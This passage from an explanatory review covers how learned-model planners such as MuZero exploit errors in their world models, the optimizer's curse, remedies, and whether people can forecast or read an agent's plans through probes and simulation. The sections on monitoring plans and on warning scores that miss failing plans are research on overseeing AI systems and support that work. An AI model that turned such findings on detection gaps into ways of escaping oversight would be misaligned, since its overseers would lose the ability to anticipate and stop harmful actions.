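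### A search tree full of impossible positions

Guei and colleagues also used the decoder to display part of a Gomoku search tree as boards. Five of the ten positions they show could not occur in a real game. In one, a player has put a stone on an occupied point. In another, Black has already won, but the search continues and White completes five in a row too. The decoded images of these impossible positions are blurry, a sign that the networks were trained on few positions like them.

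After White's late five in a row, the predicted value still favoured Black, and a few moves later it favoured Black even more strongly. The researchers then continued 500 recent games inside the model for 100 moves past the end of each game. The predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves.

This is probably because, in training, Schrittwieser and colleagues treated the end of a game as an absorbing state, which no further move can change. The network therefore learned to keep predicting the final result. It is trained to predict only five steps ahead, so training covers at most about five moves after the end, but the network seems to keep predicting the result for roughly twice that many.

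The search can therefore go through impossible positions and still return the right answer, as long as it doesn't go too far into them. Such positions become more common near the end of a game and in larger searches, because the search runs out of valid moves to add. Anyone checking MuZero's reasoning would have to allow for the possibility that a nonsensical line in the search tree didn't make the decision worse.

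### Does more search help?

A longer search considers more possibilities, but with a learned model it also applies the dynamics function more times in a row and reaches less familiar situations. The evidence on whether searching longer improves play varies by game.

| Study | Task | Simulations per move in training | Effect of searching more when playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrittwieser and colleagues | Go | 800 | Kept pace with a perfect model up to 100 times the training search |
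| Schrittwieser and colleagues | 57 Atari games | 50 | Improved up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and fell slightly |
| Guei and colleagues | 9×9 Go, Gomoku | 16 | Kept improving |
| Guei and colleagues | Pong | 18 | No change, since play was already near perfect |
| Guei and colleagues | Breakout, Ms. Pacman | 18 | Worse after thousands of simulations |
| Hamrick and colleagues | Seven tasks, without Go | 10 to 50 | At 625 simulations, a median of 4.7 points worse than at the usual number |

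The Atari results differ less than they seem. Guei and colleagues saw a clear decline in performance only at thousands of simulations, more than a hundred times the number their agents used in training. Their networks were also much smaller than the original MuZero's, so the point at which more search starts to reduce performance is probably not the same in other versions.

Guei and colleagues attribute the good results in Go to the way tree search averages its estimates. After several simulations, the average value of an action is its true value plus the average of the errors. Errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2, for example, cancel out. If the average error shrinks towards zero as the search grows, the search still settles on the best action, even though each deep estimate is less accurate than a shallow one. In 9×9 Go, averaging over 15 or 30 steps reduced the error considerably.

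But averaging doesn't reduce errors that all lean the same way, so four errors of +0.3 still average +0.3. In Pong, the errors leaned consistently in one direction, and averaging made no real difference. The Go measurements also followed games that the agent had played, so they don't cover the moves it would normally avoid, where He and colleagues found the largest errors. Averaging therefore explains why MuZero plays well in familiar positions, but it doesn't guarantee that MuZero will play well in unfamiliar ones.

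For many tasks, searching before each move adds little once MuZero is trained. Hamrick and colleagues found that agents that searched throughout training but not afterwards reached a median of 90 per cent of full MuZero's performance. The exceptions were Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) and Go, where searching before each move was sometimes crucial. In Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout, He and colleagues found that MuZero with its normal search and value network did substantially better than its policy prior alone throughout training, so we can't assume that search will add little in a new task.

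A perfect model would not have changed these results much. When Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents search with the real simulator, the median gain over their usual performance was about 2 points. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed information that no player has, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether planning helps agents cope with new situations in Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman with computer-generated mazes. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then put them in new ones. When agents planned with the learned model, more search improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Planning with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but performance still levelled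 off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved.

MuZero's model is good in familiar situations partly because MuZero gathers its own data. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes how this corrects mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the agent tends to go there, and training on the lower reward it receives improves the model. An agent that learns only from another agent's recordings gets no such correction, so it predicts wrongly and acts poorly in new situations. A planner that stops learning once it is in use also loses this correction.

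A MuZero-like planner should therefore behave fairly predictably close to its training data. A good score under those conditions is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, because a model that is accurate only along the agent's usual paths could score as well as one that is accurate everywhere. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) makes a similar criticism of standard benchmarks, which often test world models under conditions close to those in training. Its software lets researchers change an environment's colours, shapes, masses or friction and see whether planning still works.

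Measuring the model's accuracy directly is not enough either. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) reports 240 runs of a planner whose model had noise in a variable that affected which of two goals it pursued. The planner succeeded in 197 runs, walked into a hazard in 35 and ran out of time in 8. The model's total prediction error did not reflect this variation, because the outcome depended on whether the variable was wrong when the planner chose between the goals.

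Large prediction errors can also be harmless. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) presents a planner whose model learns only to predict how close each situation is to a goal. Its errors in predicting the next latent state were orders of magnitude larger than those of a model trained to match that state. Yet it reached its goals 63 per cent of the time across 17 sets of simulated movement and manipulation tasks, compared with 33 per cent for the best competing method without a world model. Training it to predict states accurately lowered its success rate. VPFlow's search, like MuZero's, is restrained. It considers only actions proposed by a policy that has learned to stay near the recorded behaviour.

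Two planners with similarly accurate models may respond to search in opposite ways. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) compared two systems, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q, on 17 tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies. Search improved TD-MPC2 on 12 tasks and made MR.Q worse on 16. They traced the harm mainly to overestimated values for actions outside the training data. These systems plan continuous movements and don't use MuZero's tree search, but the result agrees with what Hamrick and colleagues saw when they removed the prior.

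How a model learns can make a large difference to how well it copes with unfamiliar input. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared planners for a simulated robot arm that differed only in the pretrained network that encoded their camera images. When the researchers corrupted the images or hid parts of them, the planner using V-JEPA 2.1, which had learned by predicting encodings of video, did best but still completed fewer than half of its attempts (83 of 180). Planners using two other video encoders completed 12 and 1.

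## How planners exploit errors in their model

A planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the best predicted result. A plan's prediction can be good because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it. The planner has no information about which predictions are wrong, so it tends to pick plans that its model overestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation, though it happens without any intent to exploit the model.

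Suppose the corridor robot is choosing among 101 plans. One is worth 9, and the model predicts its value correctly. Each of the other 100 is worth 7, but the model's prediction is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. The prediction for each plan is therefore right on average. Yet about 50 of the plans worth 7 will have a predicted value of 10, so the planner will choose one of them and get 7 instead of 9. If there were only one plan worth 7, the planner would make this mistake half the time, but with 100 it almost certainly will.

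Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a paper on self-driving cars, prove a general version of it. Write J(a) for the predicted value of a plan a, J\*(a) for its true value, and e(a) = J(a) − J\*(a) for the model's error. The planner chooses the plan â with the highest predicted value, while the plan a\* is really the best. Since J(â) is at least as large as J(a\*),

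J\*(a\*) − J\*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a\*)

The left side is the planner's loss from not choosing the best plan. In the example, the loss is 2 and the right side is 3 − 0 = 3. If the model's errors average zero for every fixed plan, the average error on the chosen plan is at least as large as the average loss.

The formula contains only two errors, the model's error on the best plan and its error on the chosen plan. If the model is right about both, the chosen plan is as good as the best one, even if the model is badly wrong about thousands of others. But the search favours plans that the model greatly overrates, so the error on the chosen plan is likely to be large.

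The curse affects any estimate that a planner maximises, including AlphaZero's learned evaluation and a handwritten simulator with faulty physics.

Model exploitation also differs from pursuing a badly chosen reward. When a planner exploits its model, the robot receives less reward than the planner predicted. The robot that took the stairs to deliver a parcel had a badly chosen reward, but it received the 19 points its planner had predicted.

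*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces discussion of "model bias" and "compounding error" back to at least the early 2010s. The phrase "model exploitation" became common after Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) and Janner and colleagues' *When to Trust Your Model* (2019).

### Reversed rankings

A wrong model does no harm if it still ranks the plans correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation as a reversed ranking. A model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

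J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

where J is a policy's value in the real environment and Ĵ is its value according to the model.

Suppose someone spills oil on square 4 of the corridor, so that three out of four attempts to leave it fail. Going straight to the dock from square 3 is now worth 6, but a model trained before the spill still predicts 9. A dry detour that takes one extra move is worth 8, which the model predicts correctly. The model therefore rates the direct route 1 higher than the detour, when it is actually worth 2 less.

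The paper's main theorem is that such reversals are unavoidable when the set of policies is large enough. The set has to contain some policy that acts partly at random, together with all policies whose probabilities are only slightly different. On such a set, any model that does not rank the policies exactly as reality does must strictly reverse at least one pair. (The theorem leaves out cases where all policies have the same value.)

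The proof treats a policy as a list of adjustable probabilities, such as the robot's probability of going right on each square. One direction of adjustment raises the real value fastest, and one raises the model's value fastest. If the two directions differ, some small adjustment raises one value and lowers the other, so the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the two rankings are identical.

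Limiting the planner to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem still holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin, however small, of the best one. It also holds for policies that are almost deterministic.

The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, though. A model that gets probabilities wrong but still ranks policies correctly is not exploitable. A reversed ranking counts as exploitable even if the two policies' scores differ by a millionth of a point, and the theorem doesn't show that a planner would ever find the reversal. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions and a fully visible state, so it doesn't cover a robot that steers continuously and sees through a camera. For finite sets of policies, the paper finds no general condition that rules out exploitation. The theorem applies to inaccurate models whether they are written by hand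 or learned, and learned models of complicated environments are nearly always inaccurate.

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

To set aside trivial reversals, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also considers only those in which both gaps are larger than a tolerance ε. The oil example counts for any ε below 1, since its gaps are 2 and 1. With this looser definition, the paper can guarantee safety up to a certain planning horizon:

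H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

Here δ, the model's error, is the largest difference between the model's probability for an outcome and the real probability, across all states, actions and outcomes. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so a γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of ten steps.

For ε = 1 the formula simplifies to

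H = 1 + 1/√δ

An error of 0.01 therefore allows a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Cutting the error a hundredfold lengthens the safe horizon only about ninefold. A model that leaves out a one-in-five chance of slipping has an error of 0.2 and a safe horizon of about 3 steps.

The tolerance is also a larger share of the maximum score at shorter horizons. Over 11 steps a policy can earn at most 11 points, so a reversal of 1 point is about 9 per cent of the maximum. Over 101 steps it is about 1 per cent.

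ε and δ alone can't give a better guarantee, but many models will be safer than the formula implies, because δ measures the worst prediction in any situation. If a model is certain of the wrong next state in one situation, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is 2 steps, even if the planner never goes near that situation. The formula also requires probabilities for real next states, which MuZero's model doesn't produce. The formula is mainly useful for showing how quickly errors add up as a planner looks further ahead.

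### Longer searches, worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (November 2026), Tian, Wen and Li measured how often planners exploit errors in their model in practice. They compared a bad plan to an adversarial example, an image that someone has adjusted until a classifier confidently mislabels it.

Most of their tests used the cross-entropy method, a common way of planning when actions are continuous, such as how far to move and in which direction. In their main tests, a plan consists of 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the planner works as follows:

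1. It draws 300 random plans, using a bell curve for each action.
2. The world model predicts where each plan will end, and the planner measures how far that is from the goal. This distance is the plan's predicted cost.
3. The planner keeps the 30 plans with the lowest predicted cost.
4. It shifts and narrows the bell curves to fit those 30 plans.

If the best early plans all begin by moving left, later rounds will mostly try plans that do the same. After 30 rounds, or 9,000 imagined plans, the planner returns the centres of the bell curves as its plan. Unlike MuZero, this planner has no policy prior that keeps the search near familiar actions.

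Such a test normally shows only how the final plan performs, so Tian and colleagues also executed the plan reached after every round, always from the same starting point. They used the world model DINO-WM on the Wall task, in which an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The plan solved 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, but only 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, so the plans were improving according to the model while their actual success rate dropped.

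The researchers also executed 50 candidate plans from the same round to compare their predicted and true costs. At round 10, an average of 85 per cent of the predicted difference in cost between two plans appeared when they were executed. At round 20 only 44 per cent did, so by then the planner was choosing between plans mostly on the basis of the model's errors.

The researchers traced the failures on Wall to an error in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the recorded images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, and its score on held-out data looked normal, but the planner chose actions that were too large. When they retrained the model on corrected positions, the final plan solved 82 per cent of the problems. The failures therefore partly reflect one bad dataset, but they also show that a planner's search can expose an error that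 ordinary checks miss.

That explanation does not apply to other tasks. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, and measured how often the final plan failed on problems that an earlier plan had solved. It failed on between 14 and 68 per cent of these problems in seven combinations, and on at most 8 per cent in the other six. DINO-WM was in both groups. With the cross-entropy method, its final plan failed on 52 per cent of these problems in Wall, but on none in PushT (pushing a T-shaped block into place) or PointMaze (steering through a maze).

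### Spotting a bad plan in advance

To stop a bad plan, a person has to recognise it before the system carries it out. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores on Wall and on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. They measured each score by the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect warning score would get 1.

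The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Scores for detecting unusual predicted states did little better, reaching at most 0.63. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be. A person looking at a picture of one of these end states would probably see nothing wrong.

Unusual actions were not a reliable sign of failure either. As a predictor of failure, the share of actions outside the range of the training data scored 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube. Only 3 per cent of actions on Cube were outside that range, so most of the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

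It was much easier to estimate how often a planner would fail in this way. For ten of the thirteen combinations, the researchers repeated their test on a separate set of problems, and it sorted the planners into the same two groups. About 50 problems can be enough for such a test. People can therefore find out whether a planner is prone to exploiting its model's errors before they use it, if they can let it fail in a simulator. But the test has to use the same amount of search as the planner will use in practice, because a planner that does well with 10 rounds of search may do badly with 30.

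### Failures that come from the search

A plan may fail because the planner missed a better one, rather than because the model was wrong. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, estimated how often planners could have done better with the same model. They changed the cross-entropy method so that it chose one action for each block and repeated it five times, which suits models trained on blocks of five similar actions. The planner could still consider the same number of imagined plans and replan as often as before.

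Across three world models and three tasks, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts. The model therefore can't have made the other 74 failures, or 55 per cent, unavoidable. With 95 per cent confidence, the true share is at least 38 per cent.

Exploitation could still be common, because Yin and colleagues attribute a failure to the search if another planner could have avoided it with the same model, even when the model overrated the failed plan. On PushT, though, most of the improvement seems to have come from better searching. The standard planner's actions were already within the range of the training data, so the new version didn't succeed by pulling them back into that range.

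A different planner showed clear exploitation. Instead of returning the average of the best plans, it carries out the single plan with the lowest predicted cost. When Yin and colleagues made it repeat actions in the same way, its successes on PushT fell from 52 to 34 out of 96. They examined 24 of the problems closely:

| How the planner chooses, with repeated actions | Median predicted cost | Median true cost | Movements outside the training range |
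|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best plans | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.7% |
| Single best plan | 0.132 | 0.535 | 35.4% |

Both rows used the same world model. Averaging the 30 best plans probably helps because they are unlikely to share the same extreme error, whereas the single best plan is the most likely to have a large error in its favour. On Wall, where the faulty data gave all large actions the same error, the planner failed even with averaging.

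These findings are consistent with those of Tian and colleagues, even though one study found that a better search helps and the other that a longer search hurts. On Wall, the standard settings stop the search after 10 rounds, just before the plans start to get worse. At that point the planner may still be missing good plans.

### Planners that use gradients

A planner can also work out how a small change to each action would change the predicted cost, then adjust all the actions to lower it. This method, called gradient-based planning, needs far fewer imagined plans than the cross-entropy method, but it can also lead straight to the model's errors.

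*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient-based planning with the cross-entropy method on 50 PointMaze problems, using DINO-WM. The gradient-based planner steadily reduced the predicted distance to the goal, but not the real distance. With the cross-entropy method, the predicted and real distances were almost the same. Tian and colleagues later also found that the cross-entropy method didn't exploit the model's errors on PointMaze, but their results on Wall show that the method isn't always so robust.

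Planning with gradients doesn't always make exploitation worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, November 2026) tested planners on two simulated tasks where a robot must reach goals without hitting hazards, using world models learned only from recordings. One planner started with a plan found by sampling and improved it in small gradient-based steps, rejecting any step that didn't help enough.

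Younger compared the total reward predicted for each plan with the total the robot then received. Every planner overestimated the reward. With a horizon of 10 steps, the overestimate was about 2 points, twice the bonus for reaching a goal. Some of this was expected, because the value network was trained to estimate the results of better-than-average actions. The gradient-based planner overestimated no more than the sampling planners at 10 or 20 steps, and only 0.02 more at 30 steps, which is far too little to be meaningful.

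The sampled starting plan may be part of the reason. Without it, the same gradient-based method was the most optimistic planner at 20 and 30 steps, and in the main comparison it hit a hazard in 58 per cent of runs, compared with 21 per cent when it started from a sampled plan. The evidence covers only two tasks with two-dimensional actions and one trained model per setting, but it shows that a planner can use gradients without exploiting its model more than a sampling-based planner does.

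### Remedies

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the same 148 Wall problems, carrying out the final plan without replanning:

| Change | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Twice as many rounds of search | 28% |
| Three times as many plans per round | 45% |
| Actions limited to the range of the training data | 52% |
| Search stopped early | 56% |
| Penalty when several models disagree | 61% |
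| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Model retrained on corrected data | 82% |

The researchers designed a round-trip check that works backwards from the model's predictions. A small extra network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total of the five actions between them. If the plan contains a different total, the planner penalizes the plan. For example, if a plan contains a total movement of 10 but the predicted states look like the result of a movement of 5, the planner becomes less likely to choose that plan. The network estimates only the total because the same actions in a different order can lead to the same place.

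The check doesn't require retraining the world model, and it added only 0.2 per cent to planning time on Wall and 3.1 per cent on Cube. It raised success on Cube from 64 to 79 per cent. With another world model and a related sampling planner, success on Wall rose from 56 to 94 per cent. But it made no significant improvement where exploitation was already rare, and some results there were worse, such as success on PointMaze, which fell from 100 to 92 per cent. Tian and colleagues advise against adding the check in those cases. The check also can't detect an error if the planned actions and the predicted movement still agree.

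An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. Where their predictions differ, the models probably had too little data, so the planner penalises plans that depend on those predictions. This worked less well than the round-trip check on Wall, perhaps because models trained on the same faulty data can make the same mistake.

Replanning is a simpler safeguard. The system carries out a plan, checks where it ended up and plans again. Yin and colleagues found that the standard planner had failed in 179 of 600 attempts on Wall and PointMaze after its first plan, but in only 33 after its third. Replanning helps only when a mistake is reversible, so it wouldn't help a robot that has fallen down the stairs.

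Another approach is to let the planner act, record what really happens and train the model on the results. Sommer and Schilling (2026) did this with a simulated robot arm in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*. Their planner had been choosing grasps that missed the cube, because the model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway. Retraining raised success from 92.7 to 95.0 per cent with one world model and from 85.3 to 93.3 per cent with another. Doing nothing scored 56 per cent on this test, so the improvements are larger than they look. Some exploitation remained after retraining.

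Agrawal and colleagues had less success with the same idea. After they retrained DINO-WM on the gradient-based planner's own trajectories, the success rate on PointMaze rose from 68 to 88 per cent, but it stayed at 76 per cent on PushT and 80 per cent on Wall. They concluded that missing data was not the main problem. The predicted cost changed so erratically with small changes in the actions that the planner kept getting stuck in bad plans.

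Adversarial training worked better. For each training example, Agrawal and colleagues looked for a small change to the latent state or the action that would greatly increase the model's error, and trained the model to predict the right outcome despite the change. This made the predicted cost vary more smoothly. The success rate rose to 92 per cent on PushT, 96 per cent on Wall and 98 per cent on PointMaze, which matched or beat the cross-entropy method on all three. Adversarial training also needed no new trials, whereas retraining on the planner's own trajectories required a simulator.

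Other methods keep the planner close to the data the model was trained on. Janner and colleagues used only short rollouts that start from real situations, and later methods subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model's predictions are uncertain. Qu and colleagues point out that a planner that stays within its data can hardly do better than the behaviour in the data.

Going beyond the data is especially difficult in driving, where the missing experience is mostly crashes. Qu and colleagues therefore had weaker drivers make mistakes in a simulator while an expert program recorded what they should have done. The world model learned from these failures before its planner started to drive, then continued to learn from the planner's own driving. In the CARLA driving simulator, the system completed more of its routes than the comparison methods, though it had an ideal bird's-eye view of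 the traffic. The model learned about crashes from simulators that people wrote, so any mistakes in the simulators' physics could pass into it.

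## Forecasting what a planning agent will do next

Because a planner tries out sequences of actions before it moves, anyone who can read its plan gets some warning of what it will do. A network that goes straight from situation to action produces no plan to read, so a planner with a learned model may be easier to predict than other learned systems, even if its model is hard to interpret. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested this idea on the puzzle game Sokoban in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

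### Reading the plan

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. Chung and colleagues trained four kinds of agent for 25 million moves each. They then trained another neural network, the forecaster, to predict what each agent would do. The forecaster always saw the board and the agent's current action. In some runs it also saw part of the agent's internal computation:

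| Agent | How it chooses actions | What the forecaster also saw |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Tree search over a learned model | The most-visited rollout in the search |
| Thinker | A learned way of consulting a learned model | All its rollouts and a summary of its search tree |
| DRC | A network with no separate model that behaves as if it plans | Its internal numbers after each round of computation |
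| IMPALA | A network with no separate model and no sign of planning | The numbers in one of its last layers |

The forecaster had to predict an agent's next five actions, and a forecast counted as correct only if all five were right. It learned from up to 50,000 of the agent's moves, and the researchers tested it on another 10,000. The agents always took the action they rated highest, so none of their behaviour was deliberately random.

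When trained on the full 50,000 moves, the forecaster predicted all five of MuZero's actions correctly 40 per cent of the time without the plan and 87 per cent with it. If its mistakes on the five actions were independent, its accuracy on each action rose from about 83 to 97 per cent. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The internal numbers of DRC and IMPALA improved the forecasts only moderately.

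The researchers also painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and tried to forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The agents' plans greatly improved these forecasts for MuZero and Thinker. The internal numbers of DRC and IMPALA didn't help, probably because those two networks learned only from reward, which never depended on the blue square.

### Running the agent in a simulator

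Another way to forecast an agent is to run a copy of it in a simulator and watch. Chung and colleagues did this with DRC and IMPALA, using a separate world model trained alongside each agent. They ran the agent in the model for five steps and gave the result to the forecaster. For both actions and the blue square, these forecasts were even better than those that used MuZero's and Thinker's plans.

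The model was so close to the real game that the agents behaved almost identically in both. When a good simulator is available, running the agent in it is therefore a better way to predict its behavior than reading an explicit plan. Written rules that describe the environment exactly provide such a simulator, so they can help people forecast an agent even if the agent doesn't use them.

MuZero and Thinker were not simulated this way. A simulated planner has to plan at every simulated step, so forecasting five moves would have needed a model that works ten steps ahead.

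Accurate models are hard to get outside simple games, so the researchers made theirs less accurate in three ways. They shrank the model, which then predicted that the agent could push a box through a wall. They made the game ignore the agent's action a quarter of the time, which the model couldn't represent because it predicted only one outcome per action. They also displayed the character up to one step away from its true position.

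Action forecasts generally lost less accuracy when they used a planner's plan than when they used a simulation. Chung and colleagues explain that an agent in a bad simulator meets situations it never met in training and starts to behave differently, but a planner can still make a plan with a bad model. Another, simpler reason to expect this result is that MuZero chooses its actions with the same faulty model that produced the plan, so the model's errors affect both the plan and the behaviour. For the blue square, neither approach was consistently more robust.

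This part of the evidence is weaker, since the researchers trained only one agent of each kind per setting, and all four played badly when the character's position was uncertain. But it favours using plans for prediction in the cases that matter most. Simulating a self-driving car's network would also require a model that generates realistic camera images for the network's input, while reading the car's plan, if it has one, would not.

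### How far the result reaches

The plans of the MuZero in this test were easier to read than the original's. Chung and colleagues gave it Thinker's world model and trained that model to reproduce the whole visible board, including details that didn't affect the reward. The forecaster therefore saw imagined boards as well as planned actions. The original MuZero would have supplied a similar list of actions, but with latent states instead of boards. The list alone might account for much of the jump from 40 to 87 per cent, though the researchers didn't test it separately. The original would probably have helped much less with the blue square. The extra training didn't make the agent play worse, and Hamrick and colleagues' earlier test had a similar result.

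MuZero may also depart from its plan, because it searches again before every move and the new search may produce a different one. Sokoban has no chance events and no opponent, so the agent has less reason to change its plan than it would in traffic, but 13 per cent of the forecasts in Sokoban were still wrong. The forecaster was a trained network that could learn from thousands of examples when MuZero tends to abandon a plan, which a person looking at a single plan can't do.

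The comparison covers only one game and a horizon of five moves. Its results suggest that planners with a learned model are easier to forecast than networks without one. They don't show that these planners are as easy to forecast as AlphaZero, because the comparison includes no planner with written rules. AlphaZero also produces a plan, and it searches only possible positions.

The blue-square test comes closer than the action forecasts to predicting bad outcomes, because people could ask the same question about a hazard. But they have to name the hazard in advance. The predicted states in the plan also come from the planner's own model, which can be wrong without looking wrong, as in the failed plans that Tian and colleagues studied. False alarms are a problem too, as Chung and colleagues note, because people might shut down an agent that was not going to do anything unsafe.

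### Plans inside a network with no model

DRC has no world model or search procedure, but it plays Sokoban well and does better when it gets extra time to compute before moving. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC agent to find out whether it plans. They counted an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

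DRC's internal numbers have the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The researchers trained probes, which are very simple classifiers, to read from those numbers the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board.

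When the probes' outputs were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some examples, the arrows first showed a short route that was blocked, then a longer one in its place. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

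To check that the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the agent's internal numbers to represent never stepping on the squares of the short route and setting off along the long one. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Alterations of similar size based on untrained probes had this effect in about 30 per cent of cases. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for the untrained probes.

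So DRC had a plan that people could read and even change. This helps interpret the earlier forecasting test, where DRC's internal numbers improved the action forecasts only moderately. Chung and colleagues couldn't tell whether the numbers helped because they contained plans or just because they described the board more conveniently. Bush and colleagues trained their agent ten times as long, but their results make it likely that the numbers did contain plans. If so, the forecaster made much less use of those plans than of MuZero's explicit rollout. Bush and colleagues found DRC's plan partly because they guessed what a Sokoban plan would consist of and where the network would store it. People may not know what to look for in a network that controls a power grid. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a second game, but left open whether networks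 generally learn to plan.

### Chess networks that look ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that works much like AlphaZero. Its policy network can also play without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this network on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker network couldn't. A probe could predict the best move for the player's second turn in the puzzle from the network's activations with 92 per cent accuracy.

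The network also used this information. The researchers replaced its internal numbers for the square where that later move would end with those from a slightly different position. On average, this lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. Doing the same to most other squares had much less effect.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of future moves inside a chess network. They extended to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though probes could read the seventh only poorly. The network's look-ahead also covered more than one line of play. How much the later moves mattered depended heavily on the type of position, for example on whether two pieces would land on the same square. A method for reading plans that works in one kind of position may therefore miss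 them in another.

Even a plan that people read correctly may not determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the Leela chess network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer but finally chose a different one. The usual signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, and a probe could identify the later winning move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network solved.

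Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted its internal numbers so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its choice of move, it solved 72 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. They concluded that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the solution. Someone who found the winning line inside the network and expected the network to play it would have forecast the wrong move.

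An explicit planner is less prone to this mistake because its search determines the final choice. The full Leela program finds these solutions when it has enough time to search. But Leela's policy network normally serves as the policy prior for a tree search like MuZero's. If that network looks ahead internally, the search tree contains only part of the program's planning, and people who read the tree will miss the rest. Nobody seems to have checked whether MuZero's policy network looks ahead in this way.

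### Language models

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and normally has neither a separate world model nor a search procedure. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts two ways a model could write a rhyming couplet. It could improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

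Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count only the second as planning. They require that the model represent a later word internally, and that this representation both cause the model to write the word and shape the words leading up to it. Earlier research had found this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose the rhyme "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for it in the Qwen-3 family of models. In one test, a model asked what to call someone who handles financial records had to write "an" rather than "a" before "accountant". Of the five sizes they examined in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, planned reliably in such cases. Switching off its internal features for the planned words made it worse at choosing "an". In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones rarely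 built the line around it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the end of the first line in the largest Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They then swapped in activations from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B followed the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts, but the Qwen and Llama models almost never did, because they kept going back to the rhyming word in the first line. However, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. How common planning appears to be in language models therefore depends partly on the test.

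Whether the information causes the behaviour matters less for forecasting the behaviour than for changing it, since a reliable sign is useful for forecasting even if the model never uses it. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports probes of this kind for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. At the end of each sentence, a probe estimated how likely the model was to show a certain behaviour later. In every setting, it did much better than always guessing the average. Such a probe can give some warning without anyone finding a plan, but only about behaviours somebody has chosen to look for.

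### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently general agent has a world model even if its designers leave one out in the hope of making the agent easier to control.

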